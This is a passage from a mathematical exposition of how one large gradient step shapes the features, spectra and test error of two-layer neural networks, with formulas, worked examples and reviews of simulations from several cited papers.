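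Widening the network preserves more of the input but reduces the improvement from the step. Ba and colleagues prove that, at a fixed $\eta$, this improvement tends to zero as $N/d\to\infty$. The matrix $W_0W_0^\top$ grows to about $N/d$ in every direction, while the step adds a fixed amount in only one. The random features also improve with width, without any training. In the tanh example, their error approaches 0.036, the error of the best ridge regression on the inputs. In this limit, the activation's noise acts as a penalty of 0.019 on the raw inputs. This is the best value because the activation and the target are the same function and the labels are noiseless.

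More samples have the opposite effect to more neurons. Ba and colleagues show that as $n/d\to\infty$, the improvement increases with the step size, so the largest constant step is best.

Ba and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with $d=512$, averaging over 50 runs. In the first, a tanh network learned a SoftPlus target with $N/d=2$, and larger steps gave lower errors, as predicted. In the second, they varied the width of a tanh network on a ReLU target at $n/d=5$, and the improvement was clearest when the network was not too wide. In the third, they trained a ReLU network on a tanh target for 50 steps of size 0.2 and refitted the second layer after each step. The errors matched the theory in the early phase, although the theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not odd. The theoretical curves in this last test were not fully asymptotic, because they computed some quantities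 from finite matrices.

Gaussian equivalence fails once the neurons have moved too far, and the test error then falls below the predicted value. In another simulation with $d=512$, a ReLU network learned a ReLU target in steps of size 0.1. After about 30 steps, the fitted network began to correlate with the nonlinear part of the target, and from then on the equivalent linear model overestimated the error.

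## How the step size sets the number of spikes in the features

With a constant step, the second layer can fit only a linear function of the input, however much the step improves that fit. A step that grows with the sample size removes this restriction. Moniri and colleagues study $\eta=n^\alpha$ with $0<\alpha<1/2$ and show that the features acquire several spikes. The first follows the projections $\tilde X\hat\beta$ of the fresh inputs onto the learned direction, the second follows the squares of these projections, and so on. Ba and colleagues had already simulated the test error at $d=1024$ for steps across this range, but their theory covered only the two ends of the range.

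### Expanding the activation around the initial weights

For sample $i$ and neuron $j$, the step changes the input to the activation from $z_{ij}=\langle\tilde x_i,w_j\rangle$ to $z_{ij}+s_{ij}$, where

$$s_{ij}=\eta c_1\langle\tilde x_i,\hat\beta\rangle\,a_j .$$

The projection is of order 1 and $a_j$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the shift is of order $N^{\alpha-1/2}$. This is small, and we can expand:

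$$\sigma(z+s)=\sigma(z)+\sigma'(z)\,s+\tfrac12\sigma''(z)\,s^2+\dots$$

Now replace each derivative by its mean over Gaussian inputs, as in the split of the first gradient. Integration by parts gives $\mathbb E[\sigma^{(k)}(z)]=k!\,c_k$. The factorials cancel, and the $k$-th term becomes $c_ks^k$. Since $s_{ij}$ is a number for the sample times a number for the neuron, so is $s_{ij}^k$, and the matrix of $k$-th terms has rank one. Writing $\circ k$ for the $k$-th power of every entry, we get

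$$\sigma(\tilde XW_1)\approx\sigma(\tilde XW_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}c_k\,c_1^k\,\eta^k\,(\tilde X\hat\beta)^{\circ k}(a^{\circ k})^\top .$$

The fluctuating parts of the derivatives also multiply powers of $s$, but the resulting terms vanish relative to the untrained features when $\alpha<1/2$. Multiplying a random matrix entry by entry with a rank-one matrix only rescales its rows and columns, so its operator norm is multiplied by at most the largest row factor times the largest column factor. This bound is of order $N^{\alpha-1/2}$ up to logarithms.

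Moniri and colleagues expand in Hermite polynomials instead of a Taylor series, so the activation can have a kink, as centred ReLU does.

### Counting the norms

The vector $(\tilde X\hat\beta)^{\circ k}$ has $n$ entries of order 1, so its length is of order $\sqrt n$. The vector $a^{\circ k}$ has $N$ entries of order $N^{-k/2}$, so its length is of order $N^{-(k-1)/2}$. In the proportional limit, the $k$-th term therefore has norm of order

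$$n^{k\alpha+\frac12-\frac{k-1}{2}} .$$

The untrained features have norm of order $n^{1/2}$. The $k$-th term outgrows them when $k\alpha>(k-1)/2$, that is, when $\alpha>(k-1)/(2k)$. For $k=1,2,3,4$ these edges are $0$, $1/4$, $1/3$ and $3/8$, and they approach $1/2$ as $k$ increases. **The features therefore have $\ell$ learned spikes when**

$$\frac{\ell-1}{2\ell}<\alpha<\frac{\ell}{2\ell+2}.$$

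| Spikes $\ell$ | Range of $\alpha$ | Newest spike follows | Clearest $\alpha$ | $n$ for a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/4 | $\tilde X\hat\beta$ | 1/6 | $10^6$ |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/3 | $(\tilde X\hat\beta)^{\circ2}$ | 3/10 | $10^{10}$ |
| 3 | 1/3 to 3/8 | $(\tilde X\hat\beta)^{\circ3}$ | 5/14 | $10^{14}$ |

The last two columns show how slowly the ranges become distinct as $n$ grows. They are distinct only when the newest spike is well above the bulk and the next term is well below it. At the best $\alpha$ in each range, both margins equal $n^{1/(4\ell+2)}$ up to constants.

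The rule also assumes that $c_1,\dots,c_\ell$ are all non-zero. A tanh network has $c_2=0$, so its second spike appears only at $\alpha=1/3$ and aligns with the cubes. For ReLU, $c_3=0$, so the number of spikes stays at two from $\alpha=1/4$ to $3/8$. Moniri and colleagues state the non-zero condition for their results on the error. Their theorem on the singular vectors also needs it, but there they assume only $c_1\ne0$.

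### Separation by growth

With a constant step size, the spike and the bulk are of the same order, so whether the spike separates depends on constants such as $c_1$, $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$ and $\psi_2$. When the step size is inside one of the ranges above, the ratio of each learned spike to the bulk grows without bound. Every learned spike therefore separates eventually, and the constants affect only how large $n$ must be. There is no need to calculate the edge of the bulk, and the loss of alignment caused by the bulk vanishes in the limit.

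Moniri and colleagues prove this with Wedin's theorem, the counterpart of the Davis–Kahan theorem for singular subspaces. Here the perturbation is the entire matrix of untrained features. The distance between the span of the top $\ell$ left singular vectors and the span of $\tilde X\hat\beta,\dots,(\tilde X\hat\beta)^{\circ\ell}$ is at most of order

$$n^{\frac{\ell-1}{2}-\alpha\ell},$$

which tends to zero when $\alpha$ is above the lower edge.

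The theorem compares spans because singular vectors are orthogonal and the monomials are not. For a standard Gaussian $g$, the squared cosine between $g$ and $g^3$ is $3^2/15=0.6$. Each further degree makes a spike smaller by a factor of order $n^{\alpha-1/2}$, so the top singular vector aligns with the first power, and each later one aligns with what remains of the next power after projecting out the lower ones. The second vector still matches the squares, since $g$ and $g^2$ are uncorrelated. But if all three coefficients are non-zero, the third vector aligns with $g^3-3g=H_3(g)$, whose squared cosine with $g^3$ is only 0.4. Comparing the third vector with the cubes could therefore wrongly suggest that the theory had failed. The right check is to project each monomial onto the span of the top $\ell$ singular vectors and measure how much of its length remains.

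### How the error falls in steps

Gaussian equivalence fails for the trained features but still holds for the untrained ones. Moniri and colleagues therefore first replace the trained features with the untrained ones plus $\ell$ spikes, and show that this does not change the training and test errors in the limit. For the training loss, setting all second-layer weights to zero gives the mean square of the labels, so the ridge solution must have bounded norm, and a change in the features that is small compared with $\sqrt n$ has a negligible effect on the predictions. To handle the test error, they add a multiple of the test error to the training objective and show that the replacement also leaves the minimum of this combined objective unchanged in the limit.

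To state the result, let $F_0=\sigma(\tilde XW_0)$, let $\rho^2$ be the alignment of $\hat\beta$ with $\beta_*$, and define the limits

$$\tau_1=\lim\operatorname{tr}(F_0F_0^\top+\lambda nI)^{-1},\qquad \tau_2=\lim\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\tilde X^\top(F_0F_0^\top+\lambda nI)^{-1}\tilde X .$$

Moniri and colleagues compute both from a pair of coupled equations. In this notation, the training loss, which includes the ridge penalty, falls below its untrained value by

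$$\Delta_1=\lambda\tau_2\,(c_1^*)^2\rho^2\quad(\ell=1),$$
$$\Delta_2=\Delta_1+\tfrac43\,\lambda\tau_1\,(c_2^*)^2\rho^4\quad(\ell=2).$$

The first term concerns the linear part of the target, which contributes $\lambda\tau_2(c_1^*)^2$ to the untrained loss. The step removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of this contribution. More data or less label noise increases $\rho^2$ and therefore the improvement.

The second term concerns the quadratic part of the target, which acts as noise for the untrained network. The factor $\lambda\tau_1$ is the share of a noise-like label that remains in the untrained loss. The alignment appears as $\rho^4$ because squaring the projections also squares their correlation. The quadratic part has mean square $2(c_2^*)^2$, so with the factor $4/3$, even perfect alignment removes only two thirds of its contribution. The other third remains because the spike varies with $g^2$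 rather than $g^2-1$, and the centred features cannot cancel the constant. An intercept in the regression would cancel it.

The coefficient $c_2$ of the activation does not appear as a separate factor because, once a spike is far above the bulk, the second layer can use it with tiny weights, and the ridge penalty on those weights vanishes. The spike then acts like an extra regressor with no penalty. Making it larger does not reduce the error, so the error is constant inside each range of $\alpha$ and falls again only when the next spike appears. With large constant steps, the error approaches the first of these levels, which is 0.059 for the test error in the tanh example.

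The test error likewise falls by $\Gamma_1(c_1^*)^2\rho^2$ for $\ell=1$ and by a further $\Gamma_2(c_2^*)^2\rho^4$ for $\ell=2$, where $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ are non-negative and do not depend on the target. The network therefore learns the quadratic part of the target only when $\ell\geq 2$. Moniri and colleagues compare this pattern with results on longer training, in which a network learns the higher-order parts of a target one after another as training time, rather than step size, increases.

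If $c_1^*=0$, then $\rho=0$ and both improvements vanish. For a target such as $H_2$, there is no improvement at any $\alpha<1/2$, even though the features contain a spike of squares. These are squares of projections onto $\hat\beta$, which is not aligned with $\beta_*$ in this case. The network can learn the quadratic part only if the target also has a linear part, which points $\hat\beta$ towards $\beta_*$.

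A strong quadratic part of the target acts as noise in $\hat\beta$, which can reduce the improvement from the quadratic spike. For a noiseless target $H_1+c_2^*H_2$ at $d/n=0.3$, the improvement peaks at $c_2^*\approx1.5$ and then declines.

### The simulations

Moniri and colleagues tested the theory on a network with centred ReLU activation, $n=1000$, $N=500$, $d=300$ and $\lambda=0.01$. To examine the spectrum, they used the target $H_1+H_2$ with noise of variance 0.5 and a step size of $\eta=n^{0.29}\approx7.4$, which lies in the range for $\ell=2$. The histogram of singular values showed two isolated spikes, whose left singular vectors aligned with $\tilde X\hat\beta$ and $(\tilde X\hat\beta)^{\circ2}$.

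The number of spikes agrees with the theorem, but the constants do not fit so well. With the features divided by $\sqrt n$, the $k$-th term has norm

$$|c_k|\,(2k-1)!!\,\frac{\theta^k}{N^{(k-1)/2}},\qquad \theta=\eta c_1\lVert\hat\beta\rVert,$$

where $(2k-1)!!$ is 1 for $k=1$, 3 for $k=2$ and 15 for $k=3$. At these settings $\theta\approx5.3$, which gives norms of about 2.7 and 0.75 for the first two terms. The untrained bulk ends at about 1.4, so growth accounts for the first spike but not for the second.

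The BBP threshold lies below the edge, but the outlier equation for these untrained features still puts the threshold near 0.97. By this estimate, the second spike should have stayed in the bulk. Doubling the effective step would raise the second term to 3.0 and separate the spike clearly from the bulk. It would also explain the plots by Ba and colleagues. The doubling is again a guess, and finite-size effects may also contribute.

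A second simulation isolates the quadratic part by comparing two kinds of labels:

- $H_1$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1
- $H_1+H_2/\sqrt2$ without noise

Both have the same linear part and the same total mean square, so $\hat\beta$ is equally good in both cases, with $\rho^2=0.625$. The formulas for $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ give these limits for the training loss:

| First layer | $H_1$ plus noise | $H_1+H_2/\sqrt2$ |
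|---|---|---|
| random start | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| $0<\alpha<1/4$ | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| $1/4<\alpha<1/3$ | 0.61 | 0.47 |

In the simulation, the training and test errors began to differ between the two kinds of labels at about $\alpha=1/4$, as the theory predicts. The two cases differ only in whether the rest of the label is noise or a quadratic function, so this is good evidence that the network learned the quadratic part. However, the simulation does not confirm the flat steps, because the errors for both kinds of labels decreased throughout the range from 0 to $1/4$, where the theoretical limit is constant.

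Strictly, the theorem does not cover $H_2$, which is not Lipschitz, but this probably matters little here.

### Why the steps are hard to see

At $n=1000$, the range for $\ell=2$ runs from $\eta=5.6$ to $\eta=10$, and the range for $\ell=3$ ends at 13.3. Even at $\eta=10$, the second term in the paired test has a norm of only about 1.1, which is below the edge of the bulk, so the second layer can use it only partly. At $\alpha=0.29$, the bound on the distance between the two subspaces shrinks as $n^{-0.08}$. This factor is 0.58 at $n=1000$ and reaches 0.1 only at about $3\times10^{12}$ samples.

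A single network also doesn't determine the exponent $\alpha$. At $n=1000$, a step size of 10 equals $n^{1/3}$, but it also equals about $3.2\,n^{1/6}$, and the exponent $1/6$ is in the range for $\ell=1$. To test the exponents, we have to increase $n$, $d$ and $N$ together and measure how the spikes scale. For one network, the norm of each term is a better guide than $\log\eta/\log n$.

### Fresh data and the boundary cases

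All these results use fresh samples for the second layer, and Moniri and colleagues leave reuse of the first batch to future work. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*, extend the analysis to inputs from a mixture of Gaussians and also use separate samples for the two layers.

Moniri and colleagues also leave out the boundary values $\alpha=(\ell-1)/(2\ell)$ for $\ell\ge2$. At these values the $\ell$-th term and the bulk are of the same order, so constants should matter again. For example, with a step of $\eta=CN^{1/4}$, the second term has norm $3|c_2|(Cc_1\lVert\hat\beta\rVert)^2$, which does not depend on the size of the network, and we expect a spike once $C$ exceeds some threshold.

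Related random matrices behave the same way. In *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*, Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023) add a rank-one signal of strength $\gamma$ to a symmetric noise matrix with independent entries, then apply a function $f$ to every entry. If the noise is Gaussian and the first non-zero Hermite coefficient of $f$ beyond the constant has index $k$, the critical scale is $\gamma=\gamma_0N^{(k-1)/(2k)}$, with the same exponents as for the network. At this scale, the matrix behaves like noise plus a rank-one term built from the $k$-th powers of the signal, and the usual BBP transition applies. For $f(x)=|x|$ and a signal with standard Gaussian entries, their formula gives a threshold of $\gamma_0\approx0.71$. The approximation error shrinks only as $N^{-1/(2k)}$, up to logarithms, so convergence is slow here too.

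Moniri and Hassani (2024) allow several spikes at once in *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models*. They tested $f=H_2+H_3$ with signal strength $cn^{1/4}$ and sizes from 1000 to 4000. The largest eigenvalue, as a function of $c$, followed nearly the same curve at every size, but the curve for the second eigenvalue shifted with $n$ because the cubic term needs a strength of order $n^{1/3}$.

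Neither result settles the boundary cases for the network, where the entries of $\tilde XW_0$ depend on each other. Guionnet and colleagues also treat rectangular matrices, which have the right shape, but still assume independent noise entries. At the upper end, $\alpha=1/2$, the number of spikes diverges and the expansion no longer holds. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, show that the network can then fit functions beyond polynomials along the learned direction.

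## How to analyse the largest step, which reshapes the bulk

The largest step is $\eta=\bar\eta\sqrt N$ with a constant $\bar\eta$, so every neuron moves a distance of order 1. The expansion used for the polynomial spikes no longer helps, because all its powers contribute at the same order.

The analysis instead treats one direction of the input exactly. Let $v=\hat\beta/\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$ be the learned direction and $z=\langle x,v\rangle$ the projection of a fresh input onto it. Leaving aside the remainder $\Delta$ for now, neuron $j$ receives

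$$\langle x,w_j\rangle+u_jz,\qquad u_j=\bar\eta\,c_1\lVert\hat\beta\rVert\,\sqrt N a_j .$$

The numbers $\sqrt N a_j$ are standard Gaussian, so the $u_j$ are of order 1. In the tanh example with $n/d=4$, the $u_j$ have standard deviation $0.41\,\bar\eta$.

### Why Gaussian equivalence fails

Gaussian equivalence requires nearly orthogonal neurons. After the largest step, the inner product of neurons $i$ and $j$ is about $u_iu_j$. Two neurons with $u_i=u_j=1$ have a cosine of $1/2$, whose cube, $1/8$, is no longer negligible. These correlations also all come from the projection $z$, so they add up across neurons. The nonlinear part of the features is therefore no longer noise, and the second layer can use it.

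Once $z$ is fixed, the common source is gone. What remains of the input is still Gaussian, and the $\langle x,w_j\rangle$ are again almost uncorrelated. Neuron $j$ then behaves like an untrained neuron with its own activation, $\sigma(u_jz+g)$, where $g$ is standard Gaussian. Its Hermite coefficients depend on the shift $t=u_jz$:

$$c_k(t)=\frac1{k!}\,\mathbb E[\sigma(t+g)H_k(g)],\qquad c_{>1}(t)^2=\sum_{k\ge2}k!\,c_k(t)^2 .$$

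The conditional version of Gaussian equivalence is therefore

$$\sigma(\langle x,w_j\rangle+u_jz)\;\longrightarrow\;c_0(u_jz)+c_1(u_jz)\langle x,w_j\rangle+c_{>1}(u_jz)\,\xi_j ,$$

with independent standard Gaussian noise $\xi_j$. Dandi and colleagues (2023) prove that, in the proportional limit, ridge regression has the same test error on both sets of features. The proof can build on the existing central limit theorem for random features, which also holds when each neuron has a different activation. Demir and Doğan use the same argument for Gaussian mixtures, where they condition on the cluster as well as the projection.

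The error function, erf, gives simple formulas. Smoothing it with Gaussian noise only stretches it:

$$c_0(t)=\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt3),\qquad c_1(t)=c_0'(t)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{3\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/3}.$$

At $t=0$ the neuron has mean output 0 and slope 0.65. At $t=2$ the mean is 0.90 and the slope is only 0.17, because the neuron is close to saturation. The size of $z$ therefore controls how strongly the neuron responds to every other direction.

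### What the conditional model can learn

A prediction built from these features can be nonlinear in $z$, but for each fixed $z$ it is linear in the rest of the input. Any part of the target that doesn't have this form remains as error.

For a single-index target, let $\rho^2$ be the alignment of $\hat\beta$ with $\beta_*$. Expanding $H_k(\langle x,\beta_*\rangle)$ around $z$ shows that the learnable share of the degree-$k$ part is at most

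$$\rho^{2k}+k\,\rho^{2(k-1)}(1-\rho^2).$$

This share is 1 for the linear part at any alignment. At $\rho^2=0.79$, it is 0.96 for the quadratic part and 0.89 for the cubic part. In the tanh example with $n/d=4$, the lower bound on the test error falls from 0.027 to about 0.004.

The target's form matters more when there are several hidden directions. Dandi and colleagues (2023) compare $x_1+x_1x_2$ with $x_1+x_2x_3$. In both cases the gradient finds only the first coordinate. For fixed $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_2$, so the network can fit it without having learned the direction $x_2$. But $x_2x_3$ is still quadratic for fixed $x_1$, so the network cannot fit it.

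The lower bound on the error with random features is 1 for both targets. After the step, it stays at 1 for $x_1+x_2x_3$. For $x_1+x_1x_2$ it falls to $1-\rho^2$, which is 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11 at $n/d=4$, 8 and 16. In simulations with $d=256$ and the same ratios, the step sharply reduced the error for $x_1+x_1x_2$ but gave no improvement over random features for $x_1+x_2x_3$.

Width matters here too. With a fixed number of neurons, the network can fit only a function of $z$, because it needs many neurons to represent a linear function of the remaining directions. Dandi and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with

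$$f^*(x)=x_1+H_3(x_1)x_2+H_2(x_1)H_2(x_3).$$

After one step with $n$ proportional to $d$, a network of fixed width learns only $x_1$, and one with width $N$ proportional to $d$ also learns $H_3(x_1)x_2$. Learning the last term is conjectured to require $n$ and $N$ of order $d^2$.

### The first proof of an advantage

Before the conditional equivalence was available, Ba and colleagues proved that a network trained with the largest step can beat kernel methods. They had no exact formula for the error, so they constructed a good second layer by hand and used it to derive an upper bound.

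The construction selects the neurons whose initial $\sqrt N a_j$ lies within $N^{-r}$ of some chosen number, with $0<r<1/2$. It averages their outputs and gives every other neuron weight zero. The selected neurons all have nearly the same $u_j$, which we can call $\kappa$. There are about $N^{1-r}$ of them, enough for the average over their random initial weights to turn $\sigma(\kappa z+\langle x,w_j\rangle)$ into $c_0(\kappa z)$. For a single-index target with link function $g$ and many samples per dimension, the error is then close to

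$$\tau^*=\inf_\kappa\;\mathbb E_z\bigl[(g(z)-c_0(\kappa z))^2\bigr].$$

Theorem 11 of Ba and colleagues carries this over to ridge regression. For a bounded activation and $n/d$ above some constant,

$$\mathcal R_1(\lambda)\le10\,\tau^*+C\Bigl(\sqrt{\tau^*}\sqrt{\tfrac dn}+\tfrac dn\Bigr),$$

provided that $n^{\epsilon-1}<\lambda/N<n^{-\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon>0$. The penalty has to be large enough to suppress noise and small enough not to shrink the hand-built solution.

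If both the activation and the link function are erf, then $c_0(\kappa z)=\operatorname{erf}(\kappa z/\sqrt3)$, so setting $\kappa=\sqrt3$ reproduces the target exactly. Therefore $\tau^*=0$, and the error falls at least as fast as $d/n$. No kernel method in the earlier comparison can get below 0.040, the mean square of erf's nonlinear part. If both functions are tanh, $\tau^*$ is about 0.0003, at $\kappa\approx1.6$. Ten times this value is still well below tanh's linear limit of 0.027.

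The advantage depends on the activation and target functions. When both are SoftPlus, Ba and colleagues report $\tau^*\approx0.03$, while the best linear fit already has an error of about 0.02. The bound would be of no use in this case even if the theorem covered unbounded activations such as SoftPlus.

The constant $\bar\eta$ does not appear in the bound, because a network with Gaussian second-layer weights has neurons with every value of $u_j$. In a finite network, however, $\bar\eta$ matters a great deal. For erf and an accurate gradient, $u_j$ is about $0.424\,\bar\eta\sqrt Na_j$. At $\bar\eta=1$, reaching $u_j=\sqrt3$ requires a second-layer weight 4.1 standard deviations from zero, and the expected number of neurons within 0.1 standard deviations of that weight is only 0.04 out of 2000. At $\bar\eta=3$, the required weight is 1.4 standard deviations from zero, and the expected number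 rises to about 60.

### The spiked random features model

To get an exact error instead of a bound, *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* replaces the trained first layer with a simpler random matrix. In the basic version, all second-layer weights start at $1/\sqrt N$, so every neuron has the same $u_j=r$. Column $j$ of the first layer is then

$$w_j+r\,v,$$

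where $w_j$ is uniform on a sphere of squared radius $b$, and $v$ is a random unit vector with a given alignment $\rho^2$ with $\beta_*$. This is the spiked random features model. The spike has strength $r=\bar\eta\,c_1\lVert\hat\beta\rVert$ and the same alignment as $\hat\beta$. For noiseless labels, the remaining parameter is

$$b=1+\frac{\bar\eta^2}{\psi_1}\operatorname{Var}(\sigma'(g))\,\mathbb E[f^{*2}].$$

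Here $\psi_1$ refers to the batch used for the gradient. The parameter $b$ accounts for the remainder $\Delta$, which lengthens the neurons. When $b$ differs from 1, the noise $g$ inside the shifted coefficients has variance $b$. In the tanh example, $r=0.41$ and $b=1.01$ at $\bar\eta=1$, and $r=1.65$ and $b=1.15$ at $\bar\eta=4$.

The conditional model now gives the form of the test error. With perfect alignment and $b=1$, it is

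$$\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\bigl(g(z)-m\,c_0(rz)-\zeta\,z\,c_1(rz)\bigr)^2+q_1c_1(rz)^2+q_2c_{>1}(rz)^2\Bigr].$$

Only four numbers depend on the fitted second layer $\hat a$, or five when alignment is imperfect. The first, $m$, is the sum of its entries divided by $\sqrt N$. The second, $\zeta$, measures how strongly $\hat a$ correlates with the neurons' small initial components along $v$. The third and fourth, $q_1$ and $q_2$, measure how much of the other input directions and the noise passes through $\hat a$.

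Cui and colleagues compute these numbers with the replica method from statistical physics. The method treats the ridge solution as the zero-temperature state of a physical system with partition function $Z$, and needs the average of $\log Z$ over the data. It uses

$$\log Z=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{Z^s-1}{s},$$

calculates the average of $Z^s$ for whole numbers $s$, as if there were $s$ copies of the system, and then extends the result to $s=0$. Neither this extension nor the exchange of the limits $s\to0$ and $d\to\infty$ has a general proof. The calculation usually also assumes that the copies are interchangeable, which is plausible for a convex problem such as ridge regression. Cui and colleagues further assume that the singular values of the $w_j$ matrix, and the projections of $v$ and $\beta_*$ onto its singular vectors, have a joint limiting distribution.

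Their formulas agreed closely with simulations of the actual network at $d=2000$, for tanh and sine targets.

### A proof without replicas

Dandi and colleagues (2024) prove the formulas for the spiked model and extend them to a second layer whose initial weights take any finite number $k$ of distinct values. They assume an odd activation with bounded second and third derivatives, and a bounded, Lipschitz link function with mean zero and a linear part.

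The proof first simplifies the weights. If the gradient uses $n_0$ samples, with $n_0$ at least of order $d^{1+\epsilon}$, then $\hat\beta$ approaches $c_1^*\beta_*$ and the sampling noise in $\Delta$ vanishes. This leaves

$$W_1\approx W_0+\beta_*u^\top,\qquad u_j=\bar\eta\,c_1c_1^*\sqrt N a_j .$$

Lemma 3.1 states that the difference between the two sides vanishes in operator norm for every $\epsilon>0$. This looks too strong, because the error in the direction, about $\sqrt{d/n_0}$, multiplies a spike whose norm is of order $\sqrt d$. For $d=N=1000$ and $n_0=d^{1.5}\approx32{,}000$, the product is about 6, three times the norm of $W_0$. By this estimate, the lemma holds only if $n_0$ is much larger than $d^2$. With the smaller batches that the lemma allows, the alignment still tends to 1 and the error in each neuron's input still tends to zero, so the conclusions about the bulk and the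 test error probably survive.

Next, the proof splits the features into two parts whose eigenvalues differ in scale. Neurons with the same $u_j$ share the mean $c_0(u_jz)$, which varies by order 1 from sample to sample. These shared means produce up to $k$ eigenvalues of order $d$. Subtracting them leaves the centred features $\tilde\Phi$, whose eigenvalues form the bulk.

Given $z$, the centred features have covariance $c_1(uz)^2W_0^\top W_0+c_{>1}(uz)^2I$. Each sample has its own $z$ and therefore its own covariance, so the standard formula for samples with a common covariance does not apply. For a single value $u$, the deterministic equivalent of the resolvent is

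$$\Bigl(\tfrac1n\tilde\Phi^\top\tilde\Phi-\omega I\Bigr)^{-1}\;\longleftrightarrow\;\bar Q=\bigl(A\,W_0^\top W_0+B\,I-\omega I\bigr)^{-1},$$

$$A=\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\frac{c_1(uz)^2}{1+\chi(z)}\Bigr],\qquad B=\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\frac{c_{>1}(uz)^2}{1+\chi(z)}\Bigr],$$

$$\chi(z)=\frac{c_1(uz)^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(W_0^\top W_0\bar Q)+\frac{c_{>1}(uz)^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\bar Q .$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives both traces, so the equations form a closed system in the two numbers $A$ and $B$. We can solve it by guessing $A$ and $B$, computing the traces, updating $\chi$, and repeating. At $u=0$ the function $\chi$ is constant, and the equations describe the untrained bulk.

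When the $u_j$ take $k$ values, $A$ becomes a $k\times k$ matrix and $B$ a list of $k$ numbers, because neurons from different groups respond to the same $z$ with different slopes. $A$ and $B$ are the low-dimensional operators in the theorem. In the limit, the interaction between two neurons depends only on their values $u_j$ and their initial projections $\langle w_j,\beta_*\rangle$.

The test error depends on the labels as well as the bulk. Dandi and colleagues (2024) therefore append the labels and the group means to the features and find the deterministic equivalent of the resulting larger resolvent. They then add small terms to the resolvent to obtain the remaining quantities, which gives an exact formula for the error of ridge regression.

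### How the bulk changes

Smaller steps add spikes but leave the bulk looking untrained, while the largest step changes the bulk itself. Dandi and colleagues (2024) plot the bulk for a ReLU network with a sine target at $n/d=0.8$, where it becomes wider and has a longer upper tail than before training. The predicted curve matches the histogram, although the theorem does not cover ReLU because ReLU is not odd. They interpret the change as the untrained bulk merging with some of the spikes, which grow in number as $\alpha$ approaches $1/2$.

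The conditional covariance explains this more directly. A ReLU neuron's slope rises from 0.5 to nearly 1 when $uz$ is large and positive, and its output is close to zero when $uz$ is large and negative. The bulk mixes samples with strong and weak responses, and the strong ones stretch its upper end.

A saturating activation has the opposite effect on the size of the bulk. Its slope is largest at $uz=0$ and falls on both sides. The average eigenvalue of the bulk is the average variance of a feature at fixed $z$, which we can calculate exactly:

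| Activation | Average before the step | Average at $u=\sqrt3$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| erf | 0.46 | 0.23 |

A longer tail is therefore not a necessary sign of feature learning. The erf network at $u=\sqrt3$ can represent an erf target perfectly, yet its average bulk eigenvalue has halved. The missing variance has moved into the large eigenvalue, which is about $N\,\mathbb E[c_0(uz)^2]$, or 465 for $N=1000$. (Networks can also develop heavy tails over longer training, which this one-step calculation does not cover.)

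The eigenvector of that large eigenvalue has one entry per sample, and its entries follow $c_0(uz)$. Plotting them against $z$ is a good check of the theory. For erf at $u=\sqrt3$, the points should lie along a multiple of $\operatorname{erf}(z)$. A straight line would mean that the step was too small to leave the linear regime.

### Why the second layer needs several values

When all second-layer weights start equal, the only functions of $z$ available are the two in the error formula, $c_0(rz)$ and $z\,c_1(rz)$. Even with perfect alignment, the error is therefore at least the distance between the target and the best combination of these two functions.

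The function $c_0(rz)$ is easier to use than $z\,c_1(rz)$. The second layer can produce $c_0(rz)$ by averaging the neurons, which also averages out the noise. Producing $z\,c_1(rz)$ requires picking out the tiny initial components $\langle w_j,v\rangle$, which takes large weights and adds noise with a variance proportional to $d/N$. This function is therefore fully available only in a network much wider than $d$. With a very strong ridge penalty, only $c_0(rz)$ remains.

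A second starting value $r'$ adds $c_0(r'z)$ and $z\,c_1(r'z)$, and $k$ values give up to $2k$ functions. For an erf network and the target $\sin(2z)$, which rises and falls several times, the table gives the lowest error that each set of functions allows when the alignment is perfect.

| Values of $u_j$ | Functions used | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | $z$ | 0.427 |
| $\sqrt3$ | $\operatorname{erf}(z)$ | 0.307 |
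| $\sqrt3$ | $\operatorname{erf}(z)$, $z\,e^{-z^2}$ | 0.028 |
| $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3/2$ | $\operatorname{erf}(z)$, $\operatorname{erf}(z/2)$ | 0.014 |

With one value and averaging alone, the network can produce only a single sigmoid, which is monotonic. With two values, it can produce the difference $5.3\operatorname{erf}(z)-6.9\operatorname{erf}(z/2)$, which follows the sine closely over most of the Gaussian's range. Dandi and colleagues (2024) describe the one-value erf network as limited to monotonic functions. This is true of the averages, but the third row shows that a wide network can do much better.

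For an odd activation, second-layer values that differ only in sign add no new function, because $c_0(-rz)=-c_0(rz)$. The theorem's non-degeneracy condition excludes this case, which includes starting half of the second layer at $+1/\sqrt N$ and half at $-1/\sqrt N$. An odd activation without bias terms also produces only odd functions of the input, so a tanh network without biases cannot fit $z^2$, however many different values the second layer starts with.

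Giving the second-layer weights opposite signs helps ReLU, since $c_0(rz)-c_0(-rz)=rz$. Dandi and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU networks with $N=2048$ on a tanh target, starting from second-layer weights that took one, two ($1$ and $-1$) or four distinct values. The error was clearly lower with two values than with one, and the theoretical curves matched the simulations.

Gaussian second-layer weights are the limit of infinitely many values. The terms $c_0(u_jz)$ then act like random features of a one-dimensional input, which can approximate a large class of functions. The construction by Ba and colleagues uses these features when it selects the neurons with the best $\kappa$. The exact theory covers only finite $k$. For a continuous distribution, Dandi and colleagues (2024) expect the matrices to become functions and kernels, but have not proved this.

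### When the batch is proportional to the dimension

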